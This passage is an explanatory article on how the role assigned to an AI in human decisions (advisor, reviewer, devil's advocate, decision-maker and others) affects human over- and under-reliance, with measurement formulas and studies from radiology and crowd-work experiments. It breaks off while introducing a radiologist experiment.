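# Advisor, reviewer or decision-maker: how the role given to an AI changes human reliance on it

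## The roles an AI can take in a decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person uses a computer program's judgment of a case to help make a decision. For example, a loan officer uses a credit score, a judge uses an estimate of the risk of reoffending, and a doctor uses software that reads scans. Usually the program recommends an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. The program can also check an answer the person has already given, lay out the evidence without drawing a conclusion, or act by itself while a person watches. Whoever sets up the system chooses among these arrangements, and the choice can change how often people accept the program's wrong answers and reject its right ones.

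### One scan, six roles

In the *advisor* role, a program that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer might mark a shadow in the left lung as suspicious. A radiologist then looks at the mark and the X-ray and decides what to report. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the prevailing arrangement and calls the program a recommender.

In the *analyst* role, the program gives no verdict. It might outline the shadow, measure it, and list the features that count for and against cancer. The line between analysis and advice is not sharp. Ma and colleagues built an analyst for a much simpler task, in which 140 online participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics with help from small text classifiers. The screen highlighted the words for and against each category, but it also singled out the two most likely categories, which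 is partly a recommendation.

A program in the *reviewer* role comes in after the radiologist has read the film and reached a conclusion. It compares its own result with that conclusion, and in many designs it shows a message only where the two differ.

The *devil's advocate* role looks similar to the reviewer role on the screen, since the radiologist again sees an objection, but a devil's advocate objects whatever the program's own result was. In the news experiment, after the participant picked a category, the devil's advocate displayed only the evidence against that pick and one alternative to consider, even when the classifier had picked the same category. When a reviewer objects, the radiologist can infer that a second reading came out differently, even before reading the objection. Because a devil's advocate always objects, only the content of its objection can be useful.

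The program can take two other roles. As an *independent second judge*, it reads the film separately from the radiologist, neither has access to the other's result, and a rule fixed in advance combines the two readings. The rule might average two probabilities, or send the film to another radiologist whenever the readings differ. As a *decision-maker*, the program clears the film as normal and releases the report, and its reading takes effect unless a person stops or changes it.

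### The four choices inside a role

Each of these names covers four choices that a designer could make separately: who judges first, who sees whose judgment, whose answer stands if nobody acts, and what people are told. The table shows the usual choices for the X-ray.

| Role | Who judges first | Who sees whose judgment | Whose answer stands if nobody acts | What the radiologist should know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
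| Advisor | Often the program | The radiologist sees the program's answer | Nobody's: there is no report yet | How often the program is right |
| Analyst | Either | The radiologist sees evidence without a verdict | Nobody's: there is no report yet | That the display is not a recommendation |
| Reviewer | The radiologist | The radiologist sees the program's result, often only where it differs | The radiologist's | What it means when no message appears |
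| Devil's advocate | Usually the radiologist | The program receives the position; the radiologist sees the case against it | The radiologist's | That objections come in any event |
| Independent second judge | Neither | Neither sees the other's until both have finished | Whatever the rule yields | What the rule is |
| Decision-maker | The program | The overseer may see the program's answer, sometimes only on request | The program's | Which errors to catch, and how soon |

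The first row includes the word "often" because an advisor's help can come before or after the person's first judgment. The program is an advisor whether the X-ray viewer shows the suspicious area circled from the start or only after the radiologist has typed a conclusion. Ma and colleagues had all participants make a prediction before they saw any help, including those in the recommender condition. Their results are therefore evidence about advice that arrives after a first judgment, and weaker evidence about advice shown from the start.

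A person may see an AI's conclusion before reaching their own, and an AI may likewise see the person's. Among people, advice improves accuracy most when advisors judge independently, but those who seek advice sometimes undermine that independence by mentioning their own preliminary conclusion, according to the summary of *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025). Whether a radiologist's draft can influence a program depends on the program's input. An image classifier that receives only the pixels is unaffected by the draft, but a language model that also receives the draft can be influenced by it, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the draft is correct than it appears to be.

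The default answer, the one that stands if nobody acts, matters most when the person is tired or distracted. Suppose a tired radiologist ignores a message on the screen. The radiologist's reading goes out if the program is the reviewer, but the program's reading goes out if it is the decision-maker. The patient may therefore get a different report even though the program, the person and the lapse are the same.

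Of the four choices, what people are told about the AI is the easiest to change and the easiest to overlook. A radiologist who does not know that the devil's advocate objects to everything may mistake its objection for a finding, and one who does not know how accurate the program is has to guess how much weight to give its answer. Ma and colleagues removed that guesswork by telling participants that their classifier was right 90% of the time or, in the other version, 65%.

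You can't tell much about an AI's part in a decision from the name of its role. For example, *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) uses "second opinion" for an extra judgment shown beside an AI's recommendation. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk decided whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They saw each review with the AI's answer, and some also saw a further answer that the experimenters attributed to another crowd worker or another AI model. A hospital might use the same term for a program that runs every night over the day's signed X-ray reports and lists those that differ from its own readings.

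The two systems differ on all four choices, so a finding about one provides very little evidence about the other. The crowd workers had both opinions before they answered, whereas the radiologist has already signed the report by the time the AI's opinion arrives. The crowd workers saw the extra opinion even when it matched the AI's, but the radiologist sees only mismatches. In the experiment, there was no answer until the participant gave one, while the radiologist's signed report stands if nobody opens the list. Lu and colleagues told participants where the extra opinion came from. The radiologist instead needs to know whether a report is absent from the list because the program agreed with it or because the program failed to process the film.

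### Relying too much, too little, and well

*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong AI advice, as when a radiologist goes along with a program that calls a cancer harmless. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. For example, the program marks a real tumour and the radiologist dismisses the mark as a rib shadow. Both terms describe behaviour rather than trust. A radiologist may distrust a program and still follow it under time pressure. Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* for measuring trust and reliance separately.

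*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. An invented example shows why this standard is hard to meet. Suppose a program reads 100 films and gets 90 right, and a radiologist alone would get 82 right. With the program's advice, the radiologist rejects 6 of its 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 right ones. Each film has two possible answers, cancer or no cancer, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. The pair is right on the 81 films where the radiologist accepted a right answer and the 6 where the radiologist rejected a wrong one, or 87 in all. This is better than the radiologist alone but worse than the program alone, so the hospital would have had more accurate readings without the radiologist, who nevertheless caught most of the program's errors. If the radiologist had rejected 5 right answers instead of 9, the pair would have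 got 91 films right and achieved complementarity.

When a program is accurate, then, a little extra suspicion can cause more errors than it prevents, because there are many more right answers to reject. A design that only makes people warier will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Lu and colleagues found this trade-off in two experiments, with 428 and 516 participants. People who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers and rejected more of its right ones, whether the experimenters attributed the opinion to a peer or to another AI. In a third experiment, with 336 participants, some could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinion mostly agreed with the AI. This result is promising but limited, because it excludes everyone who never asked,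 and the trade-off remained across all participants.

Ideally, a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference, which is how Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance. Someone who follows a very accurate program on every film does not meet this definition, because their good results don't show that they can spot bad advice.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect evidence that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist passes a film as normal because the program did not flag a plainly visible nodule, which the radiologist would have seen unaided. Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. If the film shows nothing that a competent reader could have caught, a radiologist who accepts the program's wrong "normal" has over-relied by definition, but has not neglected any evidence.

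*Anchoring* is the pull of a first answer on later judgment, even when that answer is uninformative. For example, a radiologist who would have estimated a 30% chance of cancer might say 50% after seeing a program's estimate of 70%. Some movement would be sensible if the 70% were good information, but it is anchoring if a random number would have moved the radiologist too. People can also anchor on their own first answers, so asking the radiologist to estimate before seeing the program's answer may replace one anchor with another.

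### Where the distinctions come from

The distinction between advisor and decision-maker comes from psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, studied what is now called the judge-advisor system. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they objected that research on groups assumed equal partners and research on individuals left other people out, so neither described someone who takes advice and then decides alone. In the standard experiment, the "judge" forms an opinion, receives an advisor's opinion, and may then revise before giving the final answer, which is the outcome. This design gave later work on AI a clear rule about who has the final say and a way to measure the effect of advice by comparing the judge's answers before and after it.

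In judge-advisor experiments, judges tend to give advice too little weight, whereas today's worry is over-reliance. Treffenstädt reports that judges underweighted advice from both novices and experts, even when they received feedback on their performance, and that they also underweighted statistical forecasts that were better than their own. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not the advisor's. Another is that they think too highly of themselves. A third, that they anchor on their first opinion, has had less support in studies that compared the explanations.

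Researchers could easily adapt experiments on human advisors to study AI, since the "advisor" in many of them was already a series of computer-generated numbers. They also kept the multi-step procedure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance on AI and found that 20 used a multi-step procedure, while 4 had participants receive advice and make their judgment in a single step (some used both). Twenty of the 22 also tested novices. This literature therefore offers little direct evidence to buyers of software that shows specialists its answer immediately.

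Engineers approached the subject as a question of control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles and manipulator arms that a person operates remotely with a computer's help. Their work produced a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Further up, the computer offers a set of options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At the fifth level it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at the sixth it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at the seventh it acts and then informs the human. At the top it acts and ignores the human. The step from approval to veto matters most here because the computer's suggestion now goes ahead if the human does nothing.

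The scale mostly describes authority, and it has no obvious place for a reviewer or a devil's advocate, both of which start from something the human has already decided. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made it more flexible by separating four functions that a machine can take over, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An analyst role can then be described precisely as high automation of analysis and low automation of choice. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the separate accuracies of the human and the AI are not enough to work out the accuracy of the pair.

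The reviewer role began in medicine. The expert systems of the 1970s worked as consultants. The doctor typed in the facts and the program returned a diagnosis or a treatment, though by then the doctor often already had a plan. With Perry Miller's ATTENDING, a program from Yale in the early 1980s, an anaesthetist entered the patient's problems and the intended anaesthetic, and the program returned a written critique with risks and alternatives. At Stanford, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe made a similar change to ONCOCIN, a program for cancer chemotherapy. Doctors had found it tiresome to override its recommendations over small differences, so the new version waited for the doctor's plan and commented only on significant differences. Present-day AI reviewers still take the human's answer first and leave out minor disagreements.

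The devil's advocate began as a technique for human groups, in which one member has the job of attacking the favoured plan. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* cites past research in which groups using the technique performed better than groups that relied on experts without built-in conflict. Ma and colleagues took their roles from this literature on human advisors. They left out roles such as giving emotional support or confirming that the decision-maker is right, because their concern was accuracy. The participants who sorted news items could not question the AI devil's advocate or answer back, as members of a group can with a human one. They saw only some highlighted words and an alternative category.

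## Measuring reliance under each role

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight report an "agreement fraction", the share of people's answers that match the AI's. A hospital could use the same measure to check whether its radiologists rely too heavily on a program that reads chest X-rays, by counting how often their reports match the program's output. The number is easy to collect, but it combines answers that the AI changed with answers that would have matched anyway, and it doesn't account for whether the AI was right.

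### Why agreement misleads

If a person alone is right in 75% of cases on a yes/no task, the AI alone is right in 85%, and their errors are unrelated, then before any advice both are right in 63.75% of cases and both are wrong in 3.75%. A person who never looked at the AI's output would therefore still match it 67.5% of the time. An agreement fraction of 77% in this task would mean that advice had changed fewer than one answer in ten, although the figure might suggest heavy reliance.

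Even when a person agrees with the AI because of its influence, they may be relying on it well or badly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) considers an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if they override the AI only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

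Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general rule for yes/no tasks. Someone who overrides 30% of the answers of a 70%-accurate AI can end up anywhere from 40% to 100%, and would average 58% by choosing the overrides at random. The range narrows as agreement rises. With 90% agreement, final accuracy cannot be more than 10 points from the AI's own. (For their 66.7%-accurate AI, Jakubik and colleagues give a range of 43.3% to 77.7% at that level, but by this rule it should be 56.7% to 76.7%.)

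Measuring only accuracy can also make two explanations look equally good when they change reliance in opposite ways. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, two kinds of explanation each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when they work with an AI that is 70% accurate. One lowers agreement with the AI from 50% to 30%, and all the advice people still accept is correct. The other raises agreement to 90%, and people are wrong every time they still override the AI.

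A pilot experiment by Jakubik and colleagues suggests that agreement with a model can rise because people accept more of its wrong recommendations. They asked 121 people recruited online to decide on 12 loan applications with recommendations from a tree-based model, which was wrong on four of them. Participants who also saw the predicted financial outcome of each option tended to follow the model more often, especially when it was wrong.

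### Two acceptance rates

A more informative measure uses only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and separates those where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. In these disagreements, the *hit rate* (HR) is the share of right AI answers that the person accepts, and the *false alarm rate* (FAR) is the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated both rates from ten datasets they had assembled to compare advice with independent judgment. On average, people accepted the AI's advice in 34% of disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Other papers report HR as "relative AI reliance" and 1 − FAR as "relative self-reliance".

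FAR is narrower than over-reliance, which also includes cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. These cases matter because better advice might have corrected the person, but the AI's advice did not cause them to abandon a right answer.

The names HR and FAR come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice makes a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. The person accepts any advice whose impression passes some threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and acceptance bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them:

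d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If d′ is zero, the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative c means they tend to accept it. Someone who accepts 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice has a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so they can barely tell good advice from bad and reject most advice.

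### From acceptance rates to accuracy

A hospital also wants to know how many final answers will be right. For yes/no decisions in the advisor role, Berger and colleagues give this formula, in which pH and pAI are the accuracies of the person and the AI alone:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pAI·HR

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both initially right, where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts right advice. With pH = 0.75 and pAI = 0.85, both are right in 63.75% of cases, only the person in 11.25%, and only the AI in 21.25%. The table applies the formula to three designs. The starting design uses the average rates from the ten datasets, and the other two are invented.

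| Design | HR | FAR | d′ | c | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| Stricter design | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 73.9% | 79.2% |
| More accepting design | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 84.8% | 83.3% |

The stricter design halves FAR and improves discrimination, but it gives the least accurate answers. Compared with the starting design, it gets another 10% of the cases where only the person was right, which adds 1.1 points of accuracy, but misses another 9% of the much more common cases where only the AI was right, which subtracts 1.9 points. The more accepting design doubles FAR but is 3.3 points more accurate than the starting design.

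The stricter design's measured benefit depends on what counts as over-reliance. FAR falls by half, from 20% to 10%. But the share of wrong AI answers that people give as their final answer falls only from 40% to 32.5% if it includes cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

The formula also yields a break-even rule. When a design lowers both rates, it gains pH(1 − pAI) for each point by which FAR falls and loses (1 − pH)pAI for each point by which HR falls. It therefore improves accuracy only if

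(fall in FAR) ÷ (fall in HR) > (1 − pH)pAI ÷ pH(1 − pAI)

In the worked case, the right-hand side is 21.25 ÷ 11.25, or about 1.9, so FAR must fall at least 1.9 times as much as HR. In the stricter design, it falls only 1.1 times as much. HR falls by 9 points, so FAR would have to fall to 3% for the design to break even.

The threshold depends heavily on who is better at the task. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues used, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a design that lowered both rates would need to cut FAR more than six times as much as HR. In another, people classified book reviews with 88% accuracy and the AI with 84%, so the threshold is only 0.7. The second opinions that Lu and colleagues tested made people reject more advice, both right and wrong. They could therefore help in one task and do harm in another, even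 if they changed the two rates by the same amounts in both.

None of the three designs in the table is as accurate as the AI alone, at 85%. Telling right advice from wrong more reliably would help, as would a different threshold for accepting advice. If the bell-curve model holds, a person with the stricter design's d′ who accepted 91% of right advice and 77% of wrong advice would reach 85.7%. Most studies would call this person badly over-reliant, even though the pair would have achieved complementarity.

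These calculations rest on assumptions that may not hold in real tasks. One is that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, but both may miss the same faint shadow on an X-ray. Shared errors reduce both kinds of disagreement by the same amount, which raises the break-even threshold when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the worked case, a drop of 5 points in each kind would raise the threshold from 1.9 to 2.6. A hospital that has both sets of answers can avoid the assumption by counting the disagreements directly.

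The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If the program's job is to clear films as normal, accepting a wrong "normal" means a missed cancer, while rejecting a right one means an unnecessary follow-up scan. If the hospital counts the missed cancer as twice as bad as the unnecessary scan, the threshold in the worked case halves to 0.94 and the stricter design becomes the better choice. Anyone proposing such a design should state how much harm they assign to each error, because a lower FAR alone does not show that the design is better.

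### Accepting too little or accepting the wrong advice

A hospital that is disappointed with its results needs to know whether its radiologists accept too much or too little AI advice, or accept the wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish these problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, whether or not the AI is right. In the starting design, this probability is 29%.

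Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human answer and the AI answer, and chooses whichever answer has the better expected score. The ideal decision-maker's performance is the upper limit, called the *rational benchmark*. The lower reference point, the *rational baseline*, is the better of always following the person and always following the AI. They define over-reliance as accepting the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so the term describes a person's overall rate of acceptance, not single decisions.

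They also calculate the best score possible at the person's own reliance level, which falls between the benchmark and the person's actual score. To find it, they let the ideal decision-maker accept as much advice as the person did, but choose the most promising pieces. The benchmark minus this score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice. This score minus the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting the wrong pieces. They divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline to make experiments comparable.

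In the worked case, an ideal decision-maker who always knew which of two conflicting answers was right would reach 96.3% accuracy, accepting the AI's answer in 65% of disagreements. If limited to the starting design's reliance level of 29%, the same decision-maker would reach 84.5%. People using that design reach 80.0%, so they lose 11.8 points by accepting too little advice and 4.5 by accepting the wrong advice (the discrimination loss). With the more accepting design, these losses are 4.0 and 9.0 points. The two losses are not independent. Someone who rejected all advice would have no discrimination loss, because they would not have accepted any wrong advice.

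Nobody can know which answer is right in every disagreement, so 96.3% is a generous upper limit. Guo and colleagues face the same problem with real data. Almost every case is unique, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results would seem to know every answer. They therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions hold under both estimates.

Guo and colleagues' reanalyses of earlier experiments show why the separation is useful. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had crowd workers answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no measurable improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants accepted more advice than was ideal but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most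 of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, which a general warning to be careful would not fix. Even a well-designed experiment can hardly show complementarity when the AI is much better than the people. In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on hotel reviews, for example, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting the crowd workers' answers.

The method applies most naturally when the person must choose one of two answers. It does not yet cover numerical estimates, where a person can settle on a figure between the two.

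### When nobody records a first answer

To calculate HR, FAR and the reliance level of Guo and colleagues, researchers need to know what the person would have answered without the AI. Human-first designs record this answer before the person sees the AI's. AI-first designs don't, so a final answer that matches the AI's could mean that the person switched or that they would have given it anyway, as Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*. Researchers then have to estimate how often people switched by using data from people or trials without AI help.

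Berger and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets, in which different people had worked with and without the AI, by comparing the two groups on each case. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI and only 25% of the aided group did, the advice removed 15 of a possible 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 37.5%. The rate is undefined where the whole unaided group already agreed with the AI, so they entered zero. They also entered zero where the aided group disagreed with the AI more often than the unaided group did.

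Those zeros can distort the result in both directions. Easy cases where everybody agrees with a correct AI don't show how people treat advice, so counting them as zero makes HR look lower than it is. Replacing negative values with zero makes it look higher, because chance differences between small groups then count only when they point towards the AI. The averages of 34% and 20% therefore combine direct observations from some datasets with rougher estimates from others.

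Tejeda and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They had 60 crowd workers sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from an image classifier, and switched the classifier off for a quarter of the trials. From the unaided trials they estimated each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty, and used these to estimate the chance that the person would have classified the photograph correctly alone. The rest of the calculation is similar to the group comparison. If someone would have been right 60% of the time alone and is right 76% of the time when the AI recommends the right answer, that person has switched to the AI's answer in 16 of every 40 cases where switching was possible, or 40%.

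To check the model, the researchers ran a human-first version with 75 other participants, whose switches they could observe. The estimated and observed patterns were similar but not identical. In both versions, people switched more when they were unsure and the classifier was confident. This is good support for the method in a simple task with feedback after every trial, but learning when to trust an AI is harder in most workplaces.

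Any such estimate assumes that people who see the AI's answer first still form their own opinion and then decide whether to keep it. If the AI's answer shapes what they notice in the photograph, they may have no separate opinion to estimate. This problem affects a third reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, which used an experiment where crowd workers predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Reliance loss was lower when participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, but discrimination loss was slightly higher. Participants in the AI-first condition had given no first answers to the same cases, so this comparison is less secure than one between two recorded sets of answers.

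Asking everyone for a first answer solves the recording problem but changes what is being measured. Schoeffer and colleagues object that in many real decisions people make no independent judgment before seeing the AI's, and that people may anchor on their first guess. An HR measured this way describes the human-first design and may not apply to a hospital that shows its radiologists the program's marks from the start.

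### The same rates in other roles

An AI reviewer can object only after the person has answered, so the system has already recorded the person's first answer. HR is the share of correct objections that the person accepts, and FAR is the share of incorrect objections accepted. The hospital still has to determine whether the person or the AI was right, and it will have few cases to learn from. In the worked case, only about 11 films in 100 can count toward FAR, which limits what a small pilot can detect.

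The advisor formula does not work for a devil's advocate, because it assumes that people keep any answer the AI shares, and a devil's advocate objects to shared answers too. Measuring reliance on a devil's advocate requires two more rates, which are how often people abandon their answer when both they and the AI were right, and how often they do so when both were wrong. In the worked case, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points if people were persuaded out of 5% of the answers on which both were right, and would rise by only 3.75 points if they were persuaded out of every answer on which both were wrong.

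When an AI acts as an analyst and gives no verdict, clinicians have nothing to accept or reject, so a hospital can only compare their accuracy with and without the AI's display. Acceptance and rejection rates also don't apply when the AI is an independent second judge, because a fixed rule combines its answer with the clinician's.

For a decision-maker, HR is the share of the program's right decisions that the overseer lets stand despite privately disagreeing, and FAR is the same share for its wrong decisions. An overseer who never looks at the screen lets every decision stand, so the results are as accurate as the program. In the worked case that is 85%, better than any of the three designs in the table. To learn whether this overseer would catch an error, the hospital needs to have the overseer read films that the program got wrong, without seeing the program's answer.

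## What seeing the AI's answer first does to judgment

People who see an AI's answer before giving their own tend to end up closer to it than they would have alone. They may be anchoring on the answer, looking at less of the evidence, or sensibly treating the answer as information. The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. For example, telling radiologists how accurate a program is should help if they are treating its answer as information, but it will do little if they have stopped opening the patient's notes.

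### Three explanations

The radiologist who moves from 30% to 50% after seeing a program's estimate of 70% may be anchored. An anchored radiologist starts at 70%, adjusts downwards and stops at the first figure that seems plausible, because adjusting takes effort. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes a 1974 experiment on uninformative anchors, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 guessed 25%, and people who saw 65 guessed 45%.

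With reduced search, the radiologist might study the shadow that the program marked, skim the rest of the film and leave the notes unopened. The radiologist's 50% could then be a fair summary of the evidence they looked at. A radiologist who updates reasonably looks at everything and treats the program's 70% as one more piece of evidence. How far their estimate should move then depends on the program's accuracy, their own certainty, and how much they and the program rely on the same features of the film.

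| Explanation | What should change the size of the move | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Time and effort available for adjusting | People move even toward an answer they know to be random |
| Reduced search | How much evidence people have to look up themselves | People open fewer records, and move less if they must view everything |
| Reasonable updating | The AI's accuracy and the person's own certainty | People move further for a more accurate AI and ignore a random one |

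*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* reports that people predicting whether game-show contestants would cooperate relied more on an algorithm's flags when they saw them before the video than when they saw them after it. Updating alone can't explain this difference, because the order of the evidence shouldn't matter to someone who reasonably considers all of it. It could be explained by anchoring, or by people looking less for other evidence once they had seen the flags.

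Searching less can be reasonable, since a good program makes some checking unnecessary. Recruiters seem to adjust their effort to the quality of the AI. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters given lower-quality AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to select the AI's candidate automatically.

However, searching less after seeing the AI's answer can make decisions worse even when it is perfectly rational. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, modelled a person who weighs the value of further information against the cost of getting it and makes no errors of reasoning. They proved that AI advice can lower the expected quality of this person's decisions when three states of the world matter, but never when only two do, such as cancer or no cancer.

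In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three conditions. Treatment is worth 3 to a severe case (10% of patients) and 1 to a low-risk case (30%), but it does harm worth 3 to the remaining 60%. Without AI, the doctor runs tests, which find most of the severe cases and some of the low-risk ones. Now suppose an AI reveals without error whether a case is severe, but nothing else. The doctor treats every severe case but no longer finds it worth the effort to test the others, so all the low-risk cases go untreated. With the testing effort assumed in the example, the average benefit per patient is about 0.30 with the AI and 0.36 without it. Patients therefore do worse, although the doctor is better off once the saved effort is counted.

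### Longer decision times and deliberately wrong predictions

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang et al., 2020) tested whether more time would reduce anchoring on an AI. The researchers asked 47 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts about each student and a simple statistical model's prediction. They told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which this was true. Its accuracy on new cases was only 66.5%. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight correct predictions, choosing cases of medium difficulty in which a trained worker had a fair chance of noticing the error. This left 58.3% of the test predictions correct.

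Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in blocks of nine. Disagreement with the reversed predictions rose from 48% at 10 seconds to 67% at 25, while disagreement on the other cases stayed near 10%. The rise is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

Anchoring would produce this result, but so would the other two explanations. With fifteen more seconds, people can also read more of the facts about the student, which gives them better grounds for overruling the model. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by agreement with the AI, which cannot separate these possibilities. No one in the experiment worked without the AI, so it also doesn't show how often rushed workers make the same mistakes alone.

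A second experiment, with 479 workers, did include a group without AI. The researchers retrained the model without three useful facts that the workers could still see. This left it about 60% accurate, but the researchers again described it as 85% accurate. Four groups saw its predictions. The first had about 18 seconds for each case, and the second had either 10 or 25 seconds, chosen at random. The third had 25 seconds when the model's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. The fourth had the same times as the third and also saw whether the model's confidence was low or high.

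| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time set by its confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence label | 61.9% | 43.8% |

On the cases the model got wrong (last column), seeing its prediction cut workers' accuracy from 61.8% without AI to 37.5% (fourth row). Both groups had 25 seconds. About four in ten answers that would have been right became wrong. But seeing the prediction raised accuracy by about as much on the cases the model got right, so accuracy over all cases hardly changed.

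Extra time alone helped very little in this experiment. Workers who had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases did about as well on the model's errors as those who had 18. The label seems to have helped more, since the last two groups differed only in whether they knew the model's confidence.

### Is it a bias to follow a good adviser?

Collins objects that "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for this behaviour. The experimenters had told the workers that the model was 85% accurate, and the workers had seen it perform that well in practice, so he thinks they reasonably treated its prediction as good information. He also points out that the groups that followed less of the model's wrong advice followed less of its right advice too.

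A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 62% of the time alone, believes the model is right 85% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the worker should expect the model to be right about 78% of the time, and so should follow it unless the facts point strongly the other way. If the model is actually 60% accurate, it is right in about 48% of disagreements, so following it every time would have lowered the workers' overall accuracy only slightly. Given how accurate they believed the model to be, they followed it too rarely.

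The objection to Rastogi and colleagues' interpretation is sound. To demonstrate anchoring, they would have needed to show that people moved toward the predictions even when they knew the predictions were uninformative. The effect of the confidence label also supports Collins, because people who update sensibly should rely less on a model when they learn that its confidence is low.

The workers did not necessarily update correctly. Testing that would require varying the stated accuracy, and everyone in these experiments heard the same figure. Even if Collins is right, sensible radiologists will accept too many of a program's wrong answers if its supplier overstates its accuracy. Giving them an accurate figure for the hospital's own patients, and preferably some indication of which answers are doubtful, would correct this better than giving them extra reading time.

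Collins goes further and argues that people usually anchor too little on AI. He cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) likewise reports that people gave AI recommendations too little weight relative to their own initial opinions. Such evidence is weaker for designs that show the AI's answer first, because people who have already formed an opinion may discount the AI's answer to defend their own.

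In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) used hospital data to examine cases where radiologists overrode an AI and diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. In 54% of subsequent scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the overrides may have been mistakes, but treatment could also have cleared the blockage.

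### What radiologists do with the rest of the evidence

Experiments with professionals test updating more directly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray and was more accurate than 78% of the participants. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

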